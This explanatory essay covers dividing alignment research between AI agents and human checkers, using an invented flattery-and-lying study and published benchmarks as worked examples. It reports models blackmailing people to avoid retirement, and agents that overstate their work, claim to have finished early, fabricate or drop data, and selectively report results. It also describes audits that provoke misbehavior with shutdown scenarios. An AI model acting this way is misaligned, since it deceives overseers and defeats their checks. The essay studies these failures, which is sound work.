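# Dividing alignment research into parts AI can do and parts people can check

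## What does it mean to divide alignment research between AI and people?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of it is experimental. A researcher trains or prompts a model, measures its behavior, changes something and measures again. The daily work resembles capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more and usually measures success by benchmark scores.

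One common kind of study looks for misbehavior. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the procedure. An AI auditor places the model under test in a scenario, such as one where it will soon be shut down unless people are harmed, and tries to provoke bad behavior. Another AI model then grades the exchange. Other studies try to remove a fault. Several earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being retired, so Anthropic's researchers made new training data to address this kind of behavior, and the measured rate dropped to almost nothing from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) onward. Researchers also rehearse problems they expect to face later. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an experiment in which weak AI models taught a stronger one, much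 as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

All of these studies involve a lot of routine work, and AI agents now do much of it. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a computer and web search. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers still wrote most of their code by hand. A year later, by Leike's account, Claude wrote almost all of it, ran standard jobs such as evaluations and fine-tuning mostly on its own, and did most of the reading of transcripts. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company defines this as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled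 researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI (2026). Those sums cover all the company's research, not only alignment, and don't measure the quality of the work.

The proposal is to give AI agents the steps of a study whose results a person can check, and to leave the rest to people. Agents would mostly handle execution, such as writing experiment code, preparing data, running the same experiment under many settings, repeating published results and searching the literature. People would keep research judgment, deciding what to study, what would count as evidence, what a result means and when to stop. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives a recent version of this split. Agents get the "number-go-up" tasks, where anyone can read off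 how well the work went. People decide which numbers are worth raising, work out how AI systems might come to do harm, and interpret surprising results. The automated researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) fit this pattern, since they search for training methods that improve a model's scores on public tests of faults such as deception.

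Researchers expect the division of work between AI and people to change. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketches how this might happen. Early on, AI agents generate test scenarios, monitor other models and improve scores, while people set the targets and combine the evidence into a verdict on whether the next model is safe. Later, agents also invent the measures, propose research directions and increasingly draft the verdict. By then, the human researchers resemble a funding body reading reports from the projects it funds.

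### From split questions to split projects

The idea of getting trustworthy work from AI by dividing it into pieces predates current AI agents. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method called iterated amplification for questions whose answers nobody can judge as a whole. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. If the person and the copies together do even slightly better than one copy alone, the model can improve by learning to imitate their joint answer. The person then repeats the process with copies of the improved model.

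Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Learning from real outcomes would mean waiting ten years for each one, and a person's quick judgment may be far from the best. But a person can ask separately how useful each design would be, what it would cost and what might go wrong, and can split the cost further into construction, upkeep and disruption. Weighing the answers still takes value judgments, which the model is supposed to learn from how the person weighs them. The experiments used only five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program split up the problems in place of a person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues said these results gave no evidence about whether people can usefully split real questions.

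Starting in 2018, the research organization Ought pursued a closely related idea called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment that starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. It then considers how far that range would grow if the person could delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of its own, and if every copy then had another 100 assistants. The contributions are small and mostly free of context, and the contributors "don't know the big picture".

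The result then depends heavily on how the pieces are combined. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025), which proposes having an AI model do the splitting, uses the term "part-to-complete generalization" for the assumption that if every partial solution is acceptable, the whole will be too. The paper also gives an example of how this can fail, in which an agent has to book a restaurant that suits a group of friends. The agent has three routines: one asks a person for their favorite restaurants, one finds a restaurant everybody likes, and one books a table. If it runs them in that order, it makes one reservation. If it books before looking for a restaurant everybody likes, it reserves a table at every restaurant anyone named, even though no single routine has a fault.

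Dividing a project by who does which step differs from factored cognition, which makes the pieces small so that someone can judge each of them without grasping the whole. In a divided alignment project, the researcher keeps the whole question in view, and the agent may take on several days of engineering in one go, knowing what the work is for. The restaurant problem remains in a milder form because somebody still has to combine the results. Much of Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns errors that go unnoticed at that point.

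*A minimal viable product for alignment* (Leike, March 2022) argued for automating alignment research. On this view, people need to build an AI system that is aligned enough, and good enough at research, to speed up alignment work on its successors. They do not need to work out for themselves how to align systems far beyond human ability. The argument relies on evaluation often being easier than generation. Leike found it a lot easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, so a model that could propose a hundred ideas, or a million, might be valuable for the best of them. The field also had more good projects than people to pursue them, and automation would let an organization use computing power to make progress.

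Leike argued that if people cannot recognize a good alignment proposal, they could not adopt good proposals from human researchers either. That is fair, but it overlooks that reviewers have long practice with the mistakes people make, while Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make unfamiliar ones. Leike did concede that experimental alignment work and ordinary machine-learning work involve much the same daily tasks, so a system that speeds up alignment work may speed up machine-learning work more.

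By July 2023 this was OpenAI's plan. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team aimed to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, give it as many of the team's tasks as possible, and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) adopted the goal and asked which parts of the research people could evaluate. Number-go-up work is easiest because people can check whether a metric improved. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate but has a good record, since experiments and mathematics eventually expose bad ideas. Conceptual research lacks these tests, so people can only think about whether it is right, as they do in philosophy, where agreement is rare. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use much of the new AI labor to find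 better ways of evaluating the conceptual work. The essay also distinguishes automation from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. An AI system could do research as well as the best experts while people still read the results and stepped in when they saw a problem.

More recent plans have the same structure. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, calls experimental research the most obvious fit for current AI, and treats conceptual research and directly improving a particular system's alignment as separate problems. Anthropic wants to automate safety research so that it can keep pace as AI takes over more of AI development. Engadget reports that OpenAI is aiming for a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

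### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Whether a person can check a step depends partly on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues, building on an earlier essay by Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. Proving a theorem is crisp, and they consider writing the code for an experiment crisp too. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy.

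Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgment of it is systematically flawed. Not all fuzzy tasks are like this. People are good at judging whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. If reviewers' errors were random, adding a few more reviewers would help, but adding reviewers doesn't remove a bias they all share. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

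Alignment research has unusually many of these hard-to-supervise tasks because researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. They cannot give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Instead, they measure a proxy, such as a score on an honesty test, and then judge how well it reflects the property they care about. That judgment is hard to supervise, and so is deciding which lines of research to fund.

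Crisp tasks can still take a long time to check. Experts who would all eventually agree about a long proof may need a week to get there. Tasks that look crisp also have fuzzy ones inside them. For example, an agent that tests a model for misbehavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous reply, and any of those choices can bias the result.

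### When handing over a step pays

A researcher who delegates a step still spends time on it: specifying the task, checking what comes back, and correcting it when the check turns up a fault. Call the hours for specifying S and for checking C. Let p be the chance that the work needs correcting, R the hours a correction takes, and D the hours the researcher would need to do the step alone. Delegation saves time if

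S + C + pR < D.

Suppose a researcher wants to see how a model's deception score changes across 12 variants of a training method (the figures are invented). Writing the code, launching the runs, fixing the crashes and drawing the plots would take 10 hours by hand. Describing the job to an agent takes 1 hour, and checking the result takes 1.5 hours. In 40% of cases the researcher finds a fault that takes 2.5 hours to fix, which adds 1 hour on average. Using the agent therefore takes the researcher an average of 3.5 hours and saves 6.5.

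This calculation leaves out the errors that the check misses. Suppose the agent's script loads the same model for two of the twelve variants. Nothing crashes and the plot looks plausible, so the researcher builds forty hours of further work on it before anyone finds the mistake. People write such bugs too, so the comparison depends on how much more often one goes undetected when the agent does the work. If delegation adds one undetected bug per ten sweeps, the expected loss is four hours per sweep, and delegating still saves two and a half hours. At one per five sweeps, the expected loss is eight hours, and working alone would take less time. The break-even point is about 16% of sweeps. The errors that the check catches are a poor guide to how many it misses.

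That second number is worth taking seriously. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI models often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. A person who spent an hour and a half reading the agent's own summary would catch little of this.

Some steps take a researcher longer to delegate than to do. Suppose a researcher would need three hours with the transcripts to judge whether a lower deception score means that the model actually lies less. An agent can write a fluent answer in minutes, but to check it the researcher must read the same transcripts and think through the same alternatives. Checking therefore also takes three hours, and explaining the task to the agent adds half an hour. If the task is also hard to supervise, the check may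 not be reliable even after three hours.

Agents can also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, Leike (2026) suggests repeating an interesting result many times to gain confidence in it. This work doesn't save people time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on whether the extra evidence justifies the effort of specifying and checking the work.

Hours are also a poor measure of loss when the stakes are high. If missing an error in the sweep wasted 400 hours instead of 40, the break-even point would fall from about 16% to 1.6%. When the result helps decide whether a company releases a powerful model, it may not make sense to measure the loss in hours, and a check that was adequate for a draft plot would be far too weak.

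## Which steps of an alignment study can a person check cheaply?

A small study might test whether training a model to flatter users also makes it more likely to state things it knows to be false. Flattery alone may be little more than an annoyance, but if it leads to dishonesty, a company that trains its models on users' approval could unintentionally make them less truthful.

The researchers start with a model whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune copies of it, which means training them a little further on new examples, in this case conversations between a user and an assistant. Flattery appears in none, a quarter, half or all of the assistant's replies, depending on the copy. The researchers train three copies at each of these four levels, with different random starting points, for 12 in total. They then ask every copy the same 500 factual questions and count how often it states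 something false. The original model answered all 500 correctly several times under neutral conditions, so the researchers assume it has learned the answers. In 200 of the questions, the user first mentions a mistaken belief. In the other 300, the model plays a role in which a lie would help, such as a salesperson asked whether a herbal tea cures the flu.

The study is invented, and the checking times below are guesses for a researcher who knows the field.

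### The question and the literature

If an agent proposes this question, the person in charge can read the proposal in a minute. Judging whether it deserves a month of work takes perhaps half a day, about as long as choosing a question without the agent, because the person must consider what the team would do differently depending on the answer and what else it could study. Even then, the person may miss a better question that nobody proposed.

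Whether someone has already answered the question is easier to check, but an agent's wording can mislead. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers and asked AI models whether anyone had studied them. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. Its ordinary answers made this plain for only 8% of the questions, and mostly described related work as having already answered much of the question. A researcher who read only the ordinary answer might drop a good question. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking for the yes or no separately and having the model compare each cited paper with the question. When Zyskind assembled answers from those two checks, 95% clearly stated that the question was open.

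Confirming that the papers found in the literature search exist is about the easiest check in the study. A program can look up a paper's identifier in a database within seconds. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a large automated search of this kind, which found a fabricated reference in about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. But somebody still has to run the check. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that were accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, even though three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

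Catching a real paper that the agent misdescribes takes longer, because the checker has to open it. In Zyskind's test, models made 43 claims that a cited paper answered or nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. Numbers taken from papers need similar care. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) had seven models extract measurements of a heart-muscle protein. The models got the measured values right at least 99% of the time, but matched them to the correct preparation of the protein only 81% of the time. At ten minutes a paper, checking 20 papers takes a little over three hours.

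A missing paper is harder to notice than a false citation because the list contains nothing to look up. The checker has to search again in a different way, and the paper may exist even if that search finds nothing. In the flattery study, one paper that could easily be missed is *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), in which Baek, Li and colleagues mainly ask why models behave differently when they seem to be under evaluation. Near the end, they report fine-tuning models to be sycophantic, the field's word for telling users what they want to hear, and then testing, among other things, whether the models would lie on factual questions. The measures of misbehavior rose by less than five percentage points. This result comes close to answering the study's question, but the abstract doesn't mention it, and a search for "flattery" and "lying" might not find the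 paper.

Romanov and colleagues could tell that their search agents had missed papers because experts had already listed the papers the agents should find. An ordinary search has no such list. The references of a similar paper are a weak substitute. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), an AI judged only 51% of the papers that human authors had cited to be at least moderately relevant.

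### The measure and the data

Someone has to decide what qualifies as flattery or a lie before anyone can count them. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and reports a survey of 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviors qualify. Of the papers, 44 covered models that give in to a user's factual error, and only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or character, which is what the flattery study means by flattery. The choice of definition can reverse a result. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of the models tested on a benchmark of whether models abandon correct answers under pushback, but as the least sycophantic on a benchmark of whether they flatter people's self-image when giving advice.

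Someone also has to decide what "knows" means. In the study, a model counts as knowing an answer if it gave that answer under neutral conditions. But a model that changes its answer after a user's confident remark may have taken the remark as evidence, in which case it is mistaken, not lying. A checker can read the definition in five minutes, but testing it means thinking up borderline cases like this one and deciding how each should count, which is most of the work of writing the definition. Three hours seems reasonable for this, and the checker may still miss the same cases as whoever wrote the definition.

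Building the data is easier to check because the checker can read a sample. Suppose the agent wrote 5,000 training conversations and the checker reads 60 at random, which takes about an hour and a half. If a share *e* of the conversations contains a visible error, the chance that at least one turns up in the sample is

1 − (1 − *e*)^60.

A person who checks 60 randomly chosen items has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the error rate is 5%, but only a 26% chance if it is 0.5%. Rare errors can matter a lot if they fall mostly in one group of the data.

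Reading single examples also reveals little about what the data as a whole leaves out. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a data set for training a detector of sycophantic replies. The data set deliberately includes honest replies in which the assistant agrees with a user who is right, and these make up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples. Without them, a detector that had learned only to recognize agreement could have looked like a good detector of sycophancy. The flattery study could have a similar problem. If some of the flattering replies praise wrong answers as correct, the training directly teaches the model to state falsehoods, and the study's result only reflects what the researchers put in. A checker who reads "what a brilliant solution" won't notice this without working through the solution.

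### Code, runs and replication

Writing the code is the step that most clearly fits the crisp end of the spectrum. The checker reads the program and runs it on a few questions with known answers, which takes about an hour. Most of the errors that get past this check are silent, meaning the program runs normally and gives a plausible but wrong result. Some faults don't look like faults in the code. For example, Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent could leak the purpose of a test to the model under test by naming a file `scheming_test.py`.

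For the sweep, the checker opens the logs to confirm that all 12 runs finished, that each one loaded its own copy of the model, and that the settings differ only where they should. Half an hour is enough if the logs are complete, but they may not be, since an agent can delete a run and start another. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects. Both sometimes used only part of the data they received, or made up data, without mentioning it in the finished paper. Both also used test scores to decide which experiments to report. When Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor look for such problems, its verdicts were right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. These are older systems and newer agents may behave better,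 but a checker who sees only the final write-up would have trouble telling.

When an AI agent replicates an earlier result, a person can compare its figure with the published one in minutes. For example, the team could ask an agent to repeat Baek and colleagues' fine-tuning and see whether lying again rises by less than five points. But a match wouldn't be enough to confirm the result, because a training script that failed to change the model at all would also produce almost no rise. The checker therefore needs to see that the fine-tuned copies became more sycophantic. It would also help to reproduce a finding that isn't close to zero, such as Baek and colleagues' result that sycophancy training made models better at picking up signs of an evaluation, which was statistically significant in three of four models. All this might take an hour if the figures agree, but if they don't, finding out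 why could take days.

### The choices inside a crisp step

Computing an average is among the most clearly defined steps in research, but an agent still has to decide what to include, and in the flattery study those decisions could determine the conclusion. Suppose the copies trained without flattery state falsehoods on 10% of the questions where the user mentions a mistaken belief and on 6% of the role-play questions. For the copies trained only on flattery, the figures are 25% and 8%. The 8% is an average over three runs that scored 5%, 6% and 13%.

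| Prompts and runs included | No flattery | All flattery |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 questions, all runs | 7.6% | 14.8% |
| Role-play questions only, all runs | 6% | 8% |
| Role-play questions only, without the 13% run | 6% | 5.5% |

An agent could report that flattery training nearly doubles lying, that it raises lying slightly, or that it has no harmful effect. Each version has a decent justification. The questions with mistaken beliefs arguably measure agreement with the user, which is close to what the training taught. The run that scored 13% might have become unstable partway through training, which is a normal reason to drop a run. The agent also chooses what to graph, and plotting only the highest dose of flattery hides whether lying rises steadily with the dose. A checker can recompute any of these figures in half an hour and find no mistake.

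AI agents do reach different conclusions in this way. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one. The opposing agents' results were almost the same at first, diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and diverged further when they picked an analysis to report. Reviewers found little wrong with the individual reports. An AI review passed 86% of them, and most of the human experts who read a sample of 40 approved 31. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so anyone who wanted a particular answer could afford to keep looking for it.

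Specifying more of the task in advance helps less than one might hope. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) also specified the exact quantity to estimate, and ran nearly 5,000 analyses on three data sets. An AI auditor rejected a third of them. In one data set, the analyses that passed still disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. Changing the agent's instructions from skeptical to strongly confirmation-seeking raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points. The flattery study is a controlled experiment, so it may leave fewer choices open than survey data would. That is only partly reassuring, because the 66-point shift occurred with data from a randomized trial.

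A person could work through a list of known analysis choices, such as exclusions and averaging methods, but these lists are incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an attempt to sort 1,120 items recovered from AI analysts' work into a fixed scheme. About a third didn't fit, and in at least one case a decision outside the scheme changed the conclusion.

### What the result means and what to do next

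Suppose the study finds more false statements after flattery training, but only when the user has mentioned a mistaken belief. The model may have become less honest, it may instead have learned to agree with people, or the fine-tuning may have damaged its knowledge. To check an agent's verdict on which explanation is right, a person again has to read the transcripts, which takes about three hours.

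*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) summarizes earlier studies which found that sycophancy and truthfulness correspond to independent patterns of activity inside models, as do sycophantic agreement and flattery. This suggests that a model could become more flattering without becoming less truthful. But these studies don't show what a particular round of fine-tuning changes, because training can shift several patterns at once.

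Baek and colleagues warn that alignment researchers tend to see a striking behavior, attribute it to something hard to measure, then choose two measurable proxies and study how one affects the other. The flattery study does this, using counts of flattering replies and false statements as its proxies. Even if both counts are accurate and the link between them is real, the study may not show anything about honesty.

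A person can check even less of the decision about what to do next. The team could repeat the study using only flattery that is true, examine the model's internal activity, or drop the subject. A person can review an agent's cost estimates and reasons in an hour or two, but nobody will find out what the rejected options would have shown unless someone tries them later.

### Where should the boundary go?

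Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is the most detailed of several ways researchers have proposed to divide up this work. It is modeled on a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks, and it covers research at leading AI companies generally, not just alignment. Its six phases, as listed in Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), are Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Within these phases, Epoch AI describes over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. A 0 means AI adds nothing, a 3 means it does large parts of the task under close human direction, and a 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective.

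These ratings don't measure how hard the results are to check. At level 4, AI does most of the task and a person approves the output, but the approval could take ten minutes or a week. The phases don't separate easy checks from hard ones either, since recomputing an average and deciding what it means both seem to belong under Analyze.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, comes closer, because cheap verification is one of the five properties that, on this account, determine how quickly AI automates a task. The others are how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields it draws on. Africa sorts research into four categories:

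- **A:** carrying out a specified technical task, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model.
- **B:** open-ended technical work within a field, such as designing a new test for sycophancy.
- **C:** turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it.
- **D:** judging which research directions are worth pursuing.

Africa expects A to be automated first and D last, and regards C and D as the field's main bottleneck.

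Cotton-Barratt divides the work differently. Designing and running experiments both count as empirical work, but only once somebody has decided what the experiments are meant to achieve. Designing benchmarks and other measures counts as conceptual work, even though researchers usually do it alongside empirical work. Direct alignment work includes tasks such as auditing a particular model's training data. The flattery study would become direct work if a company used its results to remove flattering replies from its next model's training data.

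Africa and Cotton-Barratt disagree most sharply about tests. Africa puts a new sycophancy test in B, alongside other technical work, while Cotton-Barratt would treat its design as conceptual. Their positions are nearly reversed on experiments. Cotton-Barratt expects agents to both design and run them, but Africa's C includes an experiment that would reveal something important about a threat.

For the flattery study, Cotton-Barratt seems right about the test. Two sycophancy benchmarks rank the same company's models at opposite ends, so the hard part is deciding what to measure, and a person can't check that decision quickly. Africa seems right about the experiment, since choosing comparisons that can separate flattery from agreement takes similar judgment. But both categories are too broad to hand over as a whole. Once someone has defined a lie, an agent can write the 500 questions, and a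 person can check a sample of them in an afternoon.

| Step in the flattery study | What the checker looks at | Time to check | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | What a yes or a no would change | Half a day | Better questions nobody proposed |
| Literature search | Whether 20 cited papers exist and support the claims | 3 hours | Missing papers |
| Defining the measure | Borderline cases | 3 hours | Blind spots the checker shares |
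| Building data | 60 random conversations | 1.5 hours | Rare errors and missing kinds of example |
| Writing code | The program and a few known answers | 1 hour | Silent errors |
| Running the sweep | Logs of the 12 runs | 30 minutes | Deleted or repeated runs |
| Replicating a result | The published figure and signs that training worked | 1 hour | Faults shared with the original study |
| Analysis | Recomputed figures | 30 minutes | Other reasonable analyses with different answers |
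| Interpretation | Transcripts and rival explanations | 3 hours | Explanations nobody considered |
| Deciding what to do next | Costs and reasons | 1–2 hours | What the rejected options would have shown |

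## How well do AI agents carry out the checkable steps?

Quick checks save little time if the agent usually gets the work wrong, because the researcher must also spend time fixing it. Published success rates are hard to compare because tests define success differently. Suppose an agent delivers scores for all 12 copies in the flattery study, but the researcher notices that two scores come from the same copy and tells the agent to rerun one. The agent finished the task on its first attempt but got it right only on its second, with the researcher's help, so some tests would count this as a success and others as a failure.

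### Literature search

To score a literature search, testers need a list of the papers the agent should find. Coverage is the share of that list the agent finds, and the false-citation rate is the share of returned papers that don't exist. If experts list 40 papers and the agent returns 50, of which 30 are on the list and one is invented, coverage is 75% and the false-citation rate is 2%. Somebody has to read the other 19 to find out whether each is irrelevant or one the experts missed.

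The evidence for this step is weak. The count of fabricated references in biomedical papers covers finished papers, after authors and reviewers could remove errors, so we can learn little from it about how often an agent invents one. Zyskind's test used only new questions, and a model that recognizes new questions well may still miss an existing answer. That error would waste a month on the flattery study.

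Developers of research agents often don't say how they check that an idea is new. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of a research project, and found a description of any such method for only 38% of them.

### Experiment code

In 2025, agents could rarely complete a small experiment from start to finish. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2025, turned 51 published AI papers into 461 tasks. Each task gave the agent a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete starter code. Agents scored 20–35% on individual aspects such as the design or the implementation, but produced a complete, working experiment only 0.5% of the time.

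Those two results are consistent. If an experiment has four parts and an agent gets each one right 27% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right about 0.5% of the time. At 90% per part, it would get all four right about 66% of the time. Moderate progress on the parts can therefore cause a sudden jump in the share of experiments an agent gets entirely right, and we can't infer from the 0.5% what current models can do.

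Agents can now nearly always run research code that someone else has written and packaged. In the hardest version of CORE-Bench, the main test of this, an agent is given a paper's code, data and README file, and must install whatever the code needs, run it and answer questions about the output. It gets credit for a paper only if all its answers are right. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, read the logs of successful agents and found 15 errors in the tasks, including wrong reference answers. In 20 tasks, an agent could also find the answer in an existing file without running anything. On a corrected set of 39 papers, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, still got all 39 right, and several others got 38.

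GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with one set of tools and instructions and 51% with another, so when an agent performs poorly, the problem may be its setup rather than the model.

Nadgir and colleagues also had five agents repeat the tasks and state how confident they were in each answer. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, so a researcher can't use it to decide what to check.

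Of 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified, 30 were obvious: timeouts, installation problems or cases where the agent gave up. In another 18, the agent reported the wrong measure or computed it incorrectly, which a researcher could easily miss.

A small randomized experiment in the same paper suggests that agents save time even with a person involved. People tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, with or without an agent. Those with an agent took less than half as long. A fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the person finished, so the true saving was probably larger.

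Several agents now score near 100% on CORE-Bench, which leaves little room to measure further gains in accuracy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the research group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the abilities needed for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Replicating published results

Replication is harder when nobody has packaged the code, and harder still when there is no code. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, using whatever each paper's authors had released. Before any agent started, they chose one number to reproduce for each paper, usually from the least demanding experiment that still supported the main claim. For one paper, the number was 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images.

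The agent has to run its own experiment and get a result within a set tolerance of the paper's number. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 5, treats the agent's final report as unproven, traces each figure back through the logs, and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction, and copying the number from the paper scores zero. Human graders who scored the same runs without seeing the AI's scores mostly reached the same verdicts.

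| What the papers' authors released | What the agent must do | Papers reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best rate of any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 14 of 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 9 of 33 | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code from the paper | 4 of 33 | 15% |

Weighting DeepSeek's results by how common each type of release is at the conference gives a success rate of about 30%. The best current agents could probably do much better, since the four models tested do not include the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and each had only one attempt per paper. People don't always succeed either. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort, published in 2019, in which a researcher reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original authors' code, though those were different papers.

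The 41% in the top row is far below the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench, even though the agent has working materials in both cases. Part of the gap comes from the weaker models. The tasks also differ. CORE-Bench includes only papers with code that testers had already run successfully in a prepared package, while in RECLAIM the agent has to work out which experiment produces the number and get the code running on unfamiliar machines. An alignment team that wants to repeat another group's result will usually have to do both.

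Agents often got close without succeeding. On papers that required training a model, the two best agents reached at least a partial result about two-thirds of the time, but neither fully reproduced more than 27%. Agents also tended to stop early, and failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed. For the papers with the largest allowance, the agents used 6% of it and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the whole method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. A researcher can guard against this with little effort by asking for one intermediate comparison before the agent goes on.

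In PaperBench, an older replication test, agents try to replicate 20 papers from a 2024 conference without the original code. An AI judge marks their work against a long list of requirements that the papers' authors helped write. The score is a weighted share of the requirements met, which can mislead because an agent could score 60% on every paper without reproducing the main result of any.

A finished write-up is even weaker evidence. Salunkhe and colleagues describe another test, MLReplicate, which collected 45 papers produced by six automated research systems. An automated review accepted ten of them, but 59% of the human reviews of those ten identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

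### Running and monitoring sweeps

In a sweep, the agent must start many runs, keep track of them and fill in every cell of the results table. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests this among many other things. It removes the new method from the code of five award-winning papers and asks agents to invent a method that beats the older ones. The 39 sub-tasks are mostly the same comparison on different data sets or settings. The papers' own scripts compute the scores, so no AI judge is involved.

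An agent using GPT-5, a model from 2025, produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. It beat the older methods in one of 15 attempts, and in that attempt it also beat the method in the published paper. The agent managed its time badly, had trouble coordinating parallel experiments, and made little progress after about nine hours. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had similar problems. Since the agents also had to come up with the method, these figures understate how well they would run a sweep that someone else had designed.

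More recent evidence from OpenAI's researchers suggests that agents do much better at monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems. Most problems in a training run leave visible signs, such as a crash or a sudden jump in the error, but training on the wrong data may leave none. The 79% figure doesn't show how often agents catch such faults.

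### OpenAI's study of its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is the most detailed account of how agents perform on tasks that researchers needed done. Its best-known figure is that by mid-August, agents in the research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor, up from less than one before June.

This figure measures how long agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it equals 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, spread over agents that run at the same time, including those that other agents start. Five hours spent on a mistaken approach add as much to the total as five hours spent on a useful experiment, so the figure doesn't show that agents do three-quarters of the research. OpenAI also counts some people who manage projects or build infrastructure as researchers.

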